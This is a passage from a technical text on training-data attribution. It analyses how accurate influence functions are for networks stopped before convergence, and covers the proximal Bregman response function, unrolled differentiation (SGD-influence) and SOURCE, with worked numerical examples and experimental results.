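| Calculation | Change in θ |
|---|---|
| Repeat the ten steps from 0 without the data point | −1.52 |
| Exact first-order effect on the ten steps | −1.36 |
| Response formula with the final gradient | −1.20 |
| Influence function at 2.605 | −1.85 |
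| Influence function with damping 1/(ηK) = 1 | −0.92 |
| Retrain from 2.605 to convergence | −0.61 |

The gap between −1.52 and −1.36 is the usual error from treating the removal of training data as an infinitesimal change in its weight. In a stopped run, the removal also reduces the curvature, which slows the approach to the new mean. A first-order estimate accounts for only part of that slowdown.

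The response formula gives −1.20 because it assumes the data point's gradient stayed at its final value, −7.395, throughout training. The gradient actually started at −10 and shrank over the run. Its average, weighted by how much each step still matters at the end of the run, is −8.38, and using that value gives −1.36. Gradients in a network can change much more than this during training, so a formula that uses only the final gradient can be inaccurate even with the correct response.

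The influence function uses the same final gradient as the response formula but assumes that the parameters respond fully. Ten steps complete only 65% of that response, which reduces the estimate from −1.85 to −1.20. A damping of 1 reduces the assumed response to 50%, so the damped estimate understates the size of the exact first-order effect by about as much as the undamped estimate overstates it. Damping is least accurate when ησK is between about 1 and 2, and here ησK is exactly 1. This example also has no flat directions, where damping helps much more because the undamped estimate can be 100 times too large.

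Retraining from 2.605 to convergence without the data point combines a change of +1.395 from further training with a change of −2 from removing the point. Training to convergence on all four numbers would measure the effect of further training alone, and subtracting that effect leaves −2. This is the leave-one-out effect for a converged model, which differs from the −1.52 for the model that stopped early.

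The influence function can have the wrong sign even without negative curvature. It predicts that removing the data point 2 will raise θ by 0.15, because 2 is below the fitted value of 2.605. Repeating the ten steps without that point gives a θ that is 0.08 lower. The removed point no longer helps move θ away from 0, and after only ten steps this outweighs the higher mean of the remaining numbers.

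### Leave-one-out estimates for stopped regression

Ridge regression has an exact shortcut for calculating leave-one-out errors without retraining. The error the model would make on an example if retrained without it equals the model's ordinary error on that example divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, calculated with the penalty included. Early stopping closely resembles ridge regression, so one might expect the shortcut to work for stopped gradient descent too.

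*Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) explains why the shortcut is inaccurate under early stopping. Ridge regression keeps the same penalty when an example is removed, but the penalty implied by early stopping depends on the data. In the four-number example, ten steps from 0 are equivalent to a ridge penalty of 0.535 with the data point 10 and 0.635 without it. The shortcut keeps the penalty at 0.535, so it gives a change of −1.44 instead of −1.52.

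The discrepancy can be much larger in high dimensions. Patil and colleagues studied generalised cross-validation, a common variant of the shortcut that replaces each leverage with the average. They proved that it fails to converge to the true prediction error at almost every stopping time, even when the data come from a linear model with independent Gaussian features. In a simulation with 3,000 examples and 6,000 features, its estimates were very inaccurate, while exact leave-one-out retraining tracked the true error throughout the run. They also proved that exact retraining remains accurate at every step, under mild conditions on the data and a limit on the length of training. Leave-one-out error is therefore meaningful for a stopped model, but a formula designed for penalised minimisation does not capture it.

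Patil and colleagues also found an exact shortcut for gradient descent. It must account for the missing example at every step, not just the last. With n examples, about as many features, and K steps, it takes on the order of n³ + n²K + nK² operations, compared with n³K for retraining without each example in turn.

Luo and colleagues handle other smooth losses by running an approximate copy of the parameters for each removed example alongside the actual training. If θ is the current full-data parameter vector and θ̃ is the approximate copy without z, each step is

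θ̃ ← θ̃ − η(∇R₋z(θ) + H₋z(θ̃ − θ))

where R₋z is the training loss without z, and H₋z is its Hessian at θ. The bracket estimates the gradient at θ̃ from the gradient and curvature at θ, so the n copies can share most of the computation. For a quadratic loss the estimate is exact, and in the four-number example it gives −1.52.

Luo and colleagues proved that this method's error is of order 1/n² at every step of gradient descent, while the leave-one-out effect is generally of order 1/n. In their simulations, the error at the end of training fell from 0.0015 to 0.000068 when the number of examples rose from 250 to 1,000. With 1,000 examples, the method was six to seven times faster than retraining.

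The guarantee requires positive curvature in every direction throughout training, which neural networks do not have. Each step also takes on the order of np² operations, so the method is infeasible for a large model. It is still evidence that first-order methods can work before convergence if they follow the training steps. In the same simulations with stochastic gradient descent, the Newton estimate was still less accurate after 100,000 steps.

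### Stopping on a validation score

The derivation so far assumes a fixed number of steps. In practice, engineers often monitor the loss on separate validation data and keep the parameters from the step where that loss was lowest. The training data then also affect when training stops.

Suppose the validation set is the single number 2.6, and training can run for up to 100 steps. With all four data points, the best step is the tenth, at θ = 2.605. Without the data point 10, θ only rises towards 2, so the validation loss keeps falling and the last step is the best. Removing the data point now changes the result by −0.61 instead of −1.52.

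If we gradually reduce the weight of the data point, θ falls smoothly at first. After a reduction of about 5%, step 11 becomes better than step 10, and the chosen θ jumps up by about 0.14. More jumps follow as the weight falls further. The derivative at ε = 0 misses these jumps because a sufficiently small change in weight leaves the best step at 10. Differentiating through ten fixed steps misses them too.

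In a large dataset of n examples, removing one example shifts the validation loss at each step by an amount of order 1/n, so it rarely changes which step has the lowest loss. When it does, the parameters jump by at least one full update. The probability of a jump is of order 1/n and its size does not depend on n, so jumps add an average effect of order 1/n, the same order as the smooth effect that the derivative measures. The jumps can also span many steps, because validation curves are often noisy and two steps far apart in training may have almost the same loss.

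Patil and colleagues study a related rule, which picks the step with the lowest leave-one-out error. They prove that the chosen model's prediction error approaches that of the best possible step as the dataset grows. Their result doesn't show how much the choice depends on any one example.

The practical solution is to fix the number of training steps at the point where early stopping ended the run on the full dataset, and to define the leave-one-out effect for training of that length. This gives a smooth quantity that a derivative can estimate, but it leaves out the example's influence on the stopping time. Including that influence requires retraining with the stopping rule in place.

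### When the formula still works

The influence function remains a good approximation if training had nearly finished in the directions that contribute to the score. The leftover gradient g must be small enough that H⁻¹g is also small, and ησK must be large in those directions. A flat loss curve is weak evidence of either condition, because many training runs reduce the step size almost to zero at the end, so the parameters barely move even if the gradient is still large.

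Summing the influence scores is a simple way to test for a leftover gradient. At convergence, the training gradients sum to zero, so the influence scores of all n training examples also sum to zero for every query. In the four-number example, the predicted shifts sum to zero at the mean. At 2.605, they are +0.40, +0.15, −0.10 and −1.85, which add up to about −1.4, the negative of the distance to the mean.

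The sum of a query's scores over the training set estimates how much further training would lower the query's loss. If the sum is much larger than the individual scores, retraining from the trained weights will mostly measure the effect of further training. Comparing them takes almost no extra computation when the scores for the whole training set already exist, but each example's loss must include any weight decay. A sum near zero for one query is not conclusive, because the leftover gradient may happen not to affect that query, so the test should cover many queries.

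A direction with curvature σ has completed at least 95% of its response when ησK is 3 or more. For 10,000 steps with η = 0.1, this requires a curvature of at least 0.003. If the step size varied, the sum of the step sizes replaces ηK. With approximate curvatures and directions from EK-FAC, one can calculate how much of a score comes from directions below this threshold. A quicker test is to compute the scores twice, with very little damping and with damping of 1/(ηK). If the ranking of the training examples changes, the lightly damped scores depend on directions in which training had not finished.

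For a model stopped early, damping of 1/(ηK) is a better starting point than an arbitrary small constant, as long as negative curvature is not a problem. This choice still assumes that the curvature and the example's gradient stayed about the same during training. Comparing a sample of gradients from an earlier checkpoint with the final ones shows whether this is plausible. The calculation also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam gives each parameter its own step size, which changes during training, so no single value of ηK describes the run.

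The direct test of the prediction is to retrain without a few examples or groups, keeping the same starting parameters, step sizes, number of steps, weight on each remaining example and, as far as possible, data order. Retraining to convergence would test the prediction for a converged model instead of the early-stopped one.

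## What influence functions estimate on a network that has not converged

When training stops early, the influence formula can still be computed, but its result no longer approximates the effect of retraining. Bae and colleagues (2022) worked out what it approximates instead. They started with retraining from scratch, changed the procedure one step at a time until it gave the same result as the formula, and measured how much each change contributed to the difference between retraining and the formula.

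### Five differences between retraining and the formula

| Procedure | Change from the row above | Name of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without z from the original starting parameters | – | – |
| Retrain without z from the trained weights θₛ | Starting point | Warm-start gap |
| Add a penalty for moving away from θₛ | Objective | Proximity gap |
| Replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the network's predictions | Objective | Non-convergence gap |
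| Replace the objective with a quadratic approximation around θₛ | Objective | Linearisation error |
| Find the minimum with an approximate solver | Computation | Solver error |

In this terminology, a gap is the difference between the solutions of two different problems, so more accurate computation cannot close it. Linearisation and solver errors come from solving one problem inexactly. The total mismatch is at most the sum of the sizes of the five differences, and it can be smaller because they may partly cancel.

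### Many minima

The warm-start gap arises when the loss has more than one minimum. Suppose a model has two weights, u and w, and two training examples with losses ½(u + w − 2)² and ½(u − 2)². Training on both examples brings the model to the only minimum, u = 2 and w = 0, where both losses are zero. Without the second example, every point on the line u + w = 2 is a minimum.

Retraining from the trained weights changes nothing, because (2, 0) is already on that line. Retraining from scratch, at (0, 0), raises both weights equally and ends at (1, 1). For a query that depends on u, the effect of removing the second example is therefore 0 when retraining from the trained weights and −1 when retraining from scratch. The influence function gives 0, because the second example has no gradient at the trained weights. This matches the effect of retraining from the trained weights, but not from scratch.

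A network with more parameters than examples can have a valley of minima even on the full training set. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent ends at the minimum closest to its starting point, so different starting points usually lead to different minima. Logistic regression with weight decay has a single minimum, so it has no warm-start gap.

### Damping changes the objective

Adding λ to every curvature has the same effect as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² to the loss. In the four-number example, removing the data point 10 moves the minimum from 4 to 2. With λ = 1, the penalised minimum is at 3.14, a shift of −0.86. The damped influence function gives −0.75, which is fairly close to the penalised shift but far from the true shift of −2.

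Bae and colleagues note that the penalty acts much like early stopping. Damping is therefore reasonable for estimating the effect of a short period of further training, but it distorts estimates for a full period.

Stronger damping also reduces the computation required. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) sets the step size of the stochastic Neumann series from the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton Hessian, estimated at about 470 for ResNet-50. With a damping of 5, chosen for demonstration, this rule gives 200 steps. With the damping of 0.001 that Bae and colleagues used for most networks, it gives a million. Much of the reduction comes from changing the problem to one in which the parameters can hardly move.

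### The proximal Bregman response function

Addressing the non-convergence gap requires a new objective, because further training would lower the ordinary loss whether or not z was in the training set. Bae and colleagues constructed an objective for which the stopped parameters are already optimal. The parameters that minimize this objective after z is removed are called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

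The main ingredient is the Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function lies above one of its tangents. Let y be the network's output on training example i, yₛ its output at the stopped parameters, and Lᵢ the loss as a function of the output. The divergence is

Bᵢ(θ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ(y − yₛ)

A convex function never falls below its tangent, so Bᵢ is never negative, and Bᵢ is zero when the output has not changed. Subtracting the tangent removes the slope that would otherwise drive further training.

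For squared error, the divergence Bᵢ is half the squared change in the prediction and does not depend on the true target. For a classifier, minimising Bᵢ amounts to training on the stopped network's predicted probabilities instead of the labels. Suppose there are two classes and the stopped network gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. Raising this to 0.7 lowers the ordinary loss from 0.51 to 0.36 but raises Bᵢ from 0 to 0.023. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 also raises Bᵢ, to 0.020.

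The PBRF for removing z is the θ that minimises

(1/n) · (B₁(θ) + … + Bₙ(θ)) − (1/n) · L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

The divergences discourage changes in the predictions on the training set, the subtracted loss cancels z's contribution, and the penalty discourages changes in the parameters. One of the n divergences is for z itself. That divergence minus z's loss is a linear function of the network's output, so z contributes a constant slope and no curvature.

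Without the subtracted loss, the objective is zero at the stopped parameters θₛ and positive everywhere else, so θₛ is its only minimum, even if the gradient of the training loss is still large there. The implicit function theorem therefore applies to this objective at θₛ, although it does not apply to the ordinary loss there.

The curvature at that minimum is also simple. The gradient of Bᵢ multiplies the derivatives of the outputs by the change in the loss's slope since θₛ. That change is zero at θₛ, which eliminates the part of the Hessian that contains second derivatives of the network. As *Groups Don't Move as One* shows, what remains is exactly G + λI, the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian. The first-order effect of removing z is then

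(1/n) · (G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θₛ)

Researchers already used this formula for networks. The Gauss-Newton Hessian only approximates the Hessian of the training loss, but it is exact for the PBRF at θₛ. *Steering by Influence* (2026) relies on this result to justify influence scores for networks that have not converged.

For the four numbers, with training stopped at 2.605 and no damping, the PBRF for removing the data point 10 is a shift of −2.47. The influence function gives −1.85, three quarters of that, because it ignores the curvature lost when the point is removed. Repeating the ten training steps without the point gives a shift of −1.52, so a more accurate estimate of the PBRF would be further from the retraining result. With damping of λ = 1, the PBRF is −1.06 and the influence function gives −0.92, so a more accurate estimate would be closer to the retraining result. At the converged mean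 of 4, the undamped PBRF is −2, which is the exact leave-one-out effect.

### How large the gaps are

Bae and colleagues trained each network on its full dataset, then removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. They retrained from scratch, using the original starting parameters, for one and a half times as long as the original training, with the same batch order up to the original stopping point. The runs that began at θₛ lasted half as long as the original training, so the total amount of training was equal. They set the damping to 0.001, or 0.01 for a transformer, and measured each difference as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data.

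| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fully connected network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.43 | 5.39 | 3.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| VGG13, MNIST | 7.39 | 4.87 | 8.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
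| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The output scales differ between models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. For every neural network in the table, the three gaps are far larger than the two errors. The transformer, a small language model, was trained for only 10 epochs because it began to overfit after that. Its largest gap was the non-convergence gap, which was only slightly larger than the warm-start gap. In a separate test on a fully connected digit classifier, the non-convergence gap shrank as training increased from 100 to 9,000 epochs.

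A large gap does not necessarily make the ranking of the training examples inaccurate, since further training may shift all 20 networks in the same way. Bae and colleagues therefore also compared predicted and measured changes in test loss on a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch (Pearson) | Retraining from trained weights (Pearson) | PBRF (Pearson) | PBRF (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
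| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 in 95% of experiments, so most of the correlations with retraining can't be distinguished from zero. The lowest, −0.55 for the fully connected network, is doubtful because an appendix to the paper gives it as −0.10. The agreement with the PBRF is too strong to be chance, because even the lowest Pearson correlation, 0.81, has a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.92. But LeNet's Spearman correlation of 0.52 suggests that a few examples with large effects account for much of its Pearson correlation of 0.93.

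Part of the agreement may arise because the PBRF runs are less noisy. They used a learning rate ten times smaller than the original training, and their penalties keep each network near θₛ. By contrast, two runs on the ordinary loss can end up far apart for reasons unrelated to the missing example.

Bae and colleagues repeated the comparison with the ordinary Hessian for fully connected networks on four datasets. The Pearson correlations with the PBRF were still between 0.85 and 0.98, so the Gauss-Newton substitution does not explain the agreement.

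They also tried removing the effect of further training without using the PBRF. They continued training from θₛ twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and took the difference between the results. For the same four networks, this subtraction considerably raised the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates.

| Dataset | Retraining from trained weights | Same, minus the effect of further training | PBRF |
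|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because both runs minimise the ordinary training loss. Influence functions predicted something about ordinary training once the effect common to every removal was gone. But the network had already trained on the example, so the result gives no information about retraining from scratch.

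Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship between depth and the size of any of the five differences in networks of 1 to 15 hidden layers. Basu and colleagues had reported that estimates were less accurate in deeper networks. The result from Bae and colleagues weakens that claim but doesn't refute it, because they measured distances between outputs, while Basu and colleagues measured correlations with retraining. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, as one would expect if their outputs are closer to linear in the parameters. More weight decay reduced all five differences. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap.

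### The argument for a different target

Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions are accurate estimates of something other than retraining. Their argument has four premises:

1. The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps separate solutions of different problems, so they are not errors in the calculation.
2. The PBRF incorporates all three changes, and the influence formula is its first-order approximation.
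3. The remaining linearisation and solver errors are small.
4. The tasks that people use influence functions for do not depend on the exact result of retraining.

The relation between the formula and the PBRF is mathematical. Experiments showed that the remaining errors are small for single removals, but the linearisation error rose sharply when Bae and colleagues removed larger groups. Whether the PBRF is a useful target depends on the claim about people's needs, which is the hardest of the three claims to establish.

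One reason to accept that claim is that someone who asks what one image contributed does not want an answer that mostly reflects the improvement more training would have brought anyway. The PBRF excludes that improvement by design.

Bae and colleagues also tested whether the PBRF and influence functions can find mislabeled images. They gave random labels to 10% of the images in a small MNIST training set, then ranked all the images by self-influence, the estimated effect of removing an image on the loss for that same image. The top 20% by PBRF score contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 20% expected in a random sample of that size. Influence functions were similarly effective.

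The test shows that the scores are useful, but random inspection is an easy baseline to beat. A wrong label usually produces a large loss and a large gradient, and ranking the images by either one might find many of the same images without an inverse Hessian.

### Is the PBRF worth estimating?

The original experiments used small models, including a two-layer transformer. With only 20 removals per model, the weaker correlations are uncertain. In later, larger tests, Grosse and colleagues used the PBRF to check EK-FAC before applying it to language models, and Klochkov and Liu used the PBRF to check their solver settings.

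In October 2026, *Groups Don't Move as One* reported a test with 100 random groups of training examples and 100 queries for each of three models. For each group, the researchers minimised the PBRF objective numerically and compared the resulting losses with the summed influence scores. They measured agreement with R², which equals 1 for perfect predictions and, unlike correlation, penalises predictions of the wrong size. The scores ranked the groups accurately but predicted the size of the effects less accurately.

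The same paper reports better estimates after accounting for the curvature lost when a group is removed. Rescaling each group's estimated parameter shift raised R² on all three models, to a median of 0.89 for logistic regression with 30% of the data removed and 0.965 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with 1% removed. Splitting each group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients, and rescaling each cluster's contribution separately, raised these medians to 0.945 and 0.975. Part of the error in the summed scores therefore comes from ignoring the lost curvature, as in the four-number example.

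A second objection is that the PBRF makes the same local assumptions as the formula, which more removals do not address. Both start at θₛ, use the same damping and ignore how the network got there, so agreement between them cannot show that any of these choices is right. With enough damping, the two will agree almost perfectly because the parameters barely move in either, but the damping does not change the effect of actual retraining.

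Klochkov and Liu defend the PBRF on the grounds that the result of leave-one-out retraining varies with the starting parameters and the sampling of the data. The PBRF is a fixed target, which is a good reason to use it for testing solvers and curvature approximations, where any discrepancy is an error in the calculation. But that is no reason to think it describes how the training data affected the network.

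Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss important nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of connected units that carry out a computation) or a global reorganisation of the network's internal representations. They tested how well their estimates matched the PBRF, but not how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they wanted to understand.

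The most basic doubt about the PBRF is whether anyone needs its value. It describes a network that has learned from an example and is then changed slightly to raise its loss on that example, which is different from a network that never saw the example. An example seen early in training may have helped to form features that the network built on when learning from later examples, and those features remain after the small change. Someone deciding how much to pay a data owner, or asking whether a document caused a behaviour, usually wants to know what the network would be like if it had never seen the data.

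Influence functions might still be useful for finding candidates for influential documents. If they narrow a million documents down to a hundred, retraining without those hundred can test whether they mattered. This use requires only that high PBRF scores tend to go with large retraining effects, which is a much weaker condition than the two being equal. But it is still a claim about retraining, so agreement between influence functions and the PBRF cannot establish it.

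*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the PBRF to changes in a graph's connections. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the PBRF as a classical way to avoid unrealistic assumptions. However, *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) notes that researchers still do not all agree on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks.

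### Why predictions fade as retraining continues

Another explanation for the mismatch is how long retraining lasts. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examines five assumptions behind influence methods, including TracIn, which avoids the inverse Hessian by summing dot products of gradients from checkpoints saved during training.

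| Assumption | Problem in neural networks | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is convex, so each weight ε gives one set of final parameters | The loss is not convex | An invertible Hessian is enough for a nearby solution |
| The Hessian is safe to invert | Many eigenvalues are near zero and some are strongly negative | Keep only the directions with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value |
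| The path of training does not matter | Retraining may not reach the nearby solution | Follow the training steps |
| The effects of separate steps add up | A change at one step alters the gradients at later steps | Carry earlier changes forward through the Hessian |
| The final parameters change in proportion to ε | Small changes grow during training | None |

The remedy for non-convexity does not require the gradient to be zero. Schioppa and colleagues proved that, near θₛ, there is a point where the reweighted loss has the same leftover gradient as the original loss has at θₛ. The undamped influence function estimates the shift from θₛ to that point to first order. For models whose outputs are linear in the parameters, the shift equals the undamped PBRF, so it is again −2.47 in the four-number example. But retraining may end at a different point, because ordinary training is not designed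 to reach a particular leftover gradient.

Inverting the Hessian was a serious problem in their ResNet experiments. The most negative eigenvalue was about −5, so damping would have to exceed 5 to make every curvature positive, far more than the regularisation of about 0.0001. Keeping only the directions with the largest eigenvalues avoids the instability, but it also discards the flat directions, and Wang and colleagues found that accurate scores on other networks needed those directions.

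The growth of small changes is the limitation that Schioppa and colleagues could not remove. If S is the sum of the step sizes during training, they proved that the distance between the original and reweighted runs is at most

CεS(1 + e^(2AS))

where C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change with the parameters. The bound still shrinks in proportion to ε. But the exponential factor can become so large that a first-order estimate works only for an ε far smaller than the weight of a whole example.

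Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance between runs to check whether they actually diverge as fast as the upper bound allows. They continued training BERT, a language model, on sentiment classification and ResNet on CIFAR-10, with and without extra weight on 16 training examples. Both runs used the same batch order and all the same other random choices. The distance between their parameters grew exponentially with S, quickly at first and then at a slower fitted rate of between 30 and 130 per unit of S. At a rate of 30, the distance grows about twentyfold when S increases by 0.1.

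Negative curvature can produce this growth, because each gradient step then enlarges an existing difference instead of shrinking it.

To see whether the divergence harms predictions, they reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracked the loss on 16 test examples during further training. At every step, they correlated the changes in loss with influence scores computed at the start. They ran the experiment 25 times for BERT and 9 times for ResNet, with different examples each time. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell quickly to around zero. For ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily. The correlation also had a high early peak for a vision transformer, and it faded for the language model T5 too.

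Schioppa and colleagues concluded that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited amount of fine-tuning, but not of retraining from scratch. Random differences between runs cannot explain why the predictions get worse as fine-tuning continues, because the researchers had removed those differences. Averaging over random seeds may still reveal an effect that is hard to see in individual runs.

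They also criticised the PBRF for relying on convexity. This is only partly right, because the PBRF requires the loss to be convex in the network's outputs, not in its parameters, and common losses meet that condition. The two sets of results are compatible because the PBRF's penalties keep a network close to θₛ however long the optimisation runs, so the influence estimate can remain accurate. Ordinary training has no such penalties, so the network moves away from the region where the estimate is valid.

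Influence estimates that stay accurate only briefly can still help correct an existing model. For a wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the class the model should have predicted, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. On sentiment classification, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples with the same original label. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Labels in both datasets are mostly correct, so the procedure often replaced a right label with a wrong one. It tested whether the chosen examples could change a prediction, a local question that suits influence functions, but did not test whether those examples had caused the error.

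## Differentiating through the training run

When training stops early, the final parameters depend on the steps that led to them, and a formula that uses only the final parameters cannot recover that dependence. Unrolled differentiation instead changes an example's weight at each step that used the example, then follows the resulting change in the parameters to the end of the run. The method doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, so it applies equally well to a run that stopped early or one whose training data changed halfway through.

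### From one step to the last

Suppose each training step uses a random batch of B examples. To remove z gradually, multiply its loss by 1 + ε, so that ε = −1 removes it completely. (In the earlier derivations, ε was an addition to the average loss, and removal meant ε = −1/n.) If R_k is the average loss over batch k, a step whose batch contains z becomes

θ_{k+1} = θ_k − η_k∇R_k(θ_k) − (η_k/B)ε∇L(z, θ_k)

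With D_k again the derivative of θ_k with respect to ε at ε = 0, and H_k the Hessian of R_k at θ_k, differentiating the step gives

D_{k+1} = (I − η_kH_k)D_k − (η_k/B)∇L(z, θ_k)

At steps whose batch does not contain z, the last term is absent. The matrix I − η_kH_k describes how one training step changes a small displacement of the parameters. It shrinks the displacement in directions of positive curvature and enlarges it in directions of negative curvature, so negative curvature does not reverse the sign of the estimate.

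If the run has T steps and uses z only at step t, removing z changes the final parameters by approximately

(η_t/B) · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ∇L(z, θ_t)

The dot product of this vector with the query gradient ∇L(q, θ_T) estimates the effect on the query. If the run uses z several times, each use adds a term of the same form. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara introduced this estimate in 2019 and called it SGD-influence, after stochastic gradient descent.

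We can check the formula on the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. Training starts at 0 and uses each number once, in batches of one, with η = 0.1.

| Order of the data | Final θ | True change without the 10 | SGD-influence | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 2, 3 | 1.29 | −0.73 | −0.73 | −2.18 |
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 1.50 | −0.94 | −0.94 | −2.12 |

The data point matters more when it comes last, because no later steps undo its effect. The influence function greatly overestimates the effect in both orders and ranks the two orders the wrong way round. SGD-influence is exact here because the loss is quadratic and the run uses each number only once. With repeated passes it would not be exact, because removing the data point would also remove its curvature from later steps, and a first-order estimate leaves that change out.

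### Why every parameter vector is needed

Multiplying out the matrices would be impossible for a large network, but the calculation can run backwards from the query using only vectors. It starts with u = ∇L(q, θ_T) and repeats two operations for k = T − 1, T − 2, …, 0:

1. For each example z in batch k, add (η_k/B)uᵀ∇L(z, θ_k) to its score.
2. Replace u with u − η_kH_ku.

One backward pass computes the scores of all the training examples for one query, using one Hessian-vector product per step. Both operations use the parameters θ_k, but the pass uses them in the reverse of the order in which training produces them. The simplest solution is to save every parameter vector. For ResNet-50, each vector takes up 102 megabytes, so a run of 100,000 steps would fill about 10 terabytes.

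Running the calculation forwards avoids this storage but requires tracking a separate derivative vector for every training example. Bae and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the largest model anyone had used exact unrolling on had about 300,000 parameters. For larger models, Hara and colleagues proposed unrolling only the last pass through the data, which misses any effect an example had earlier in training.

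### SOURCE: a run in a few segments

SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the individual steps with a few segments of training. Within each segment, it treats the gradients and Hessians as varying randomly around fixed averages, independently from step to step, and replaces the varying learning rates with their average.

Take one direction with average curvature σ, and let b be the average component of z's gradient in that direction. For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, SOURCE needs two quantities. The first is the change that removing z from this segment causes by the end of it:

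r = (b/n) · (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

This is the response formula for a stopped run, with an exponential in place of (1 − ησ)^K. The second is the fraction of an earlier change that survives the segment:

s = e^(−ηKσ)

With three segments, the total change in the parameters is

s₃s₂r₁ + s₃r₂ + r₃

In a full network, each segment has a vector r and a matrix s, because the directions of curvature can differ between segments. The score is the dot product of the total with the query gradient.

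Suppose all three segments have 100 steps, η = 0.1 and the same curvature. The response within each segment is then almost the same as in the earlier example of a run stopped after 100 steps. The table shows the share of each segment's response that remains after later training.

| Curvature σ | Surviving one later segment | Surviving two later segments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 14% |
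| 0.01 | 90% | 82% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% |

Under these assumptions, an example used only in the first segment affects the final model almost entirely through the flat directions, because later training overwrites its effect in the steep ones.

With a single segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function with damping 1/(ηK), except that it uses the average gradient and curvature over the run instead of the final ones. It computes these averages from saved checkpoints. In most experiments, Bae and colleagues saved six checkpoints, two for each of three segments, and estimated the curvature with EK-FAC. Because EK-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton Hessian, no curvature is negative and the exponentials cannot grow without limit.

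Every checkpoint needs its own curvature estimate and a gradient for every training example, so six checkpoints take about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment first, which reduces the factor to three. Each segment involves something close to an inverse-Hessian-vector product, so Wang and colleagues also applied their ASTRA solver to SOURCE, which adds hundreds of solver steps.

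SOURCE estimates the average effect of an example over random batch orders, so it does not need a record of which steps used the example. But it needs checkpoints and learning rates, which developers often do not publish. Bae and colleagues also warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically within a segment while a large transformer is pretraining. Using more segments would help, but would take more computation.

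### SOURCE before convergence

Bae and colleagues first compared the methods on networks trained close to convergence. They measured the linear datamodeling score (LDS) by retraining on random halves of the data. These are the results for a small network trained for 20 epochs on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images.

| Method | LDS from one trained model | LDS averaged over ten models |
|---|---|---|
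| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Hydra also follows the training run, but its fast version sets every H_k to zero, so an early example's effect never fades during later training. This version's low score suggests that following the training path helps little without the curvature along it.

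Bae and colleagues tested early stopping on modified versions of FashionMNIST and Concrete, a regression dataset on the strength of concrete. They corrupted 30% of the labels or target values, trained for only three epochs to avoid overfitting, and saved a checkpoint after each epoch. SOURCE had the highest LDS on both datasets. Influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better in the experiments near convergence.

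The response formula may explain why TracIn moved ahead. After a short run, the response is close to ηK in all but the steepest directions. TracIn weights every direction equally, which is roughly right in this case, while an influence function gives far too much weight to the flat directions.

The size of SOURCE's advantage is harder to interpret because the influence functions in this comparison used damping of only 0.00000001. Training on the FashionMNIST task lasted three epochs, or about 280 steps, with an effective learning rate of about 0.1 after allowing for momentum. For that run, the analysis behind SOURCE implies damping of about 0.036. Bae and colleagues did not test an influence function with that much damping, so one checkpoint and a better damping value might achieve some of the same gain.

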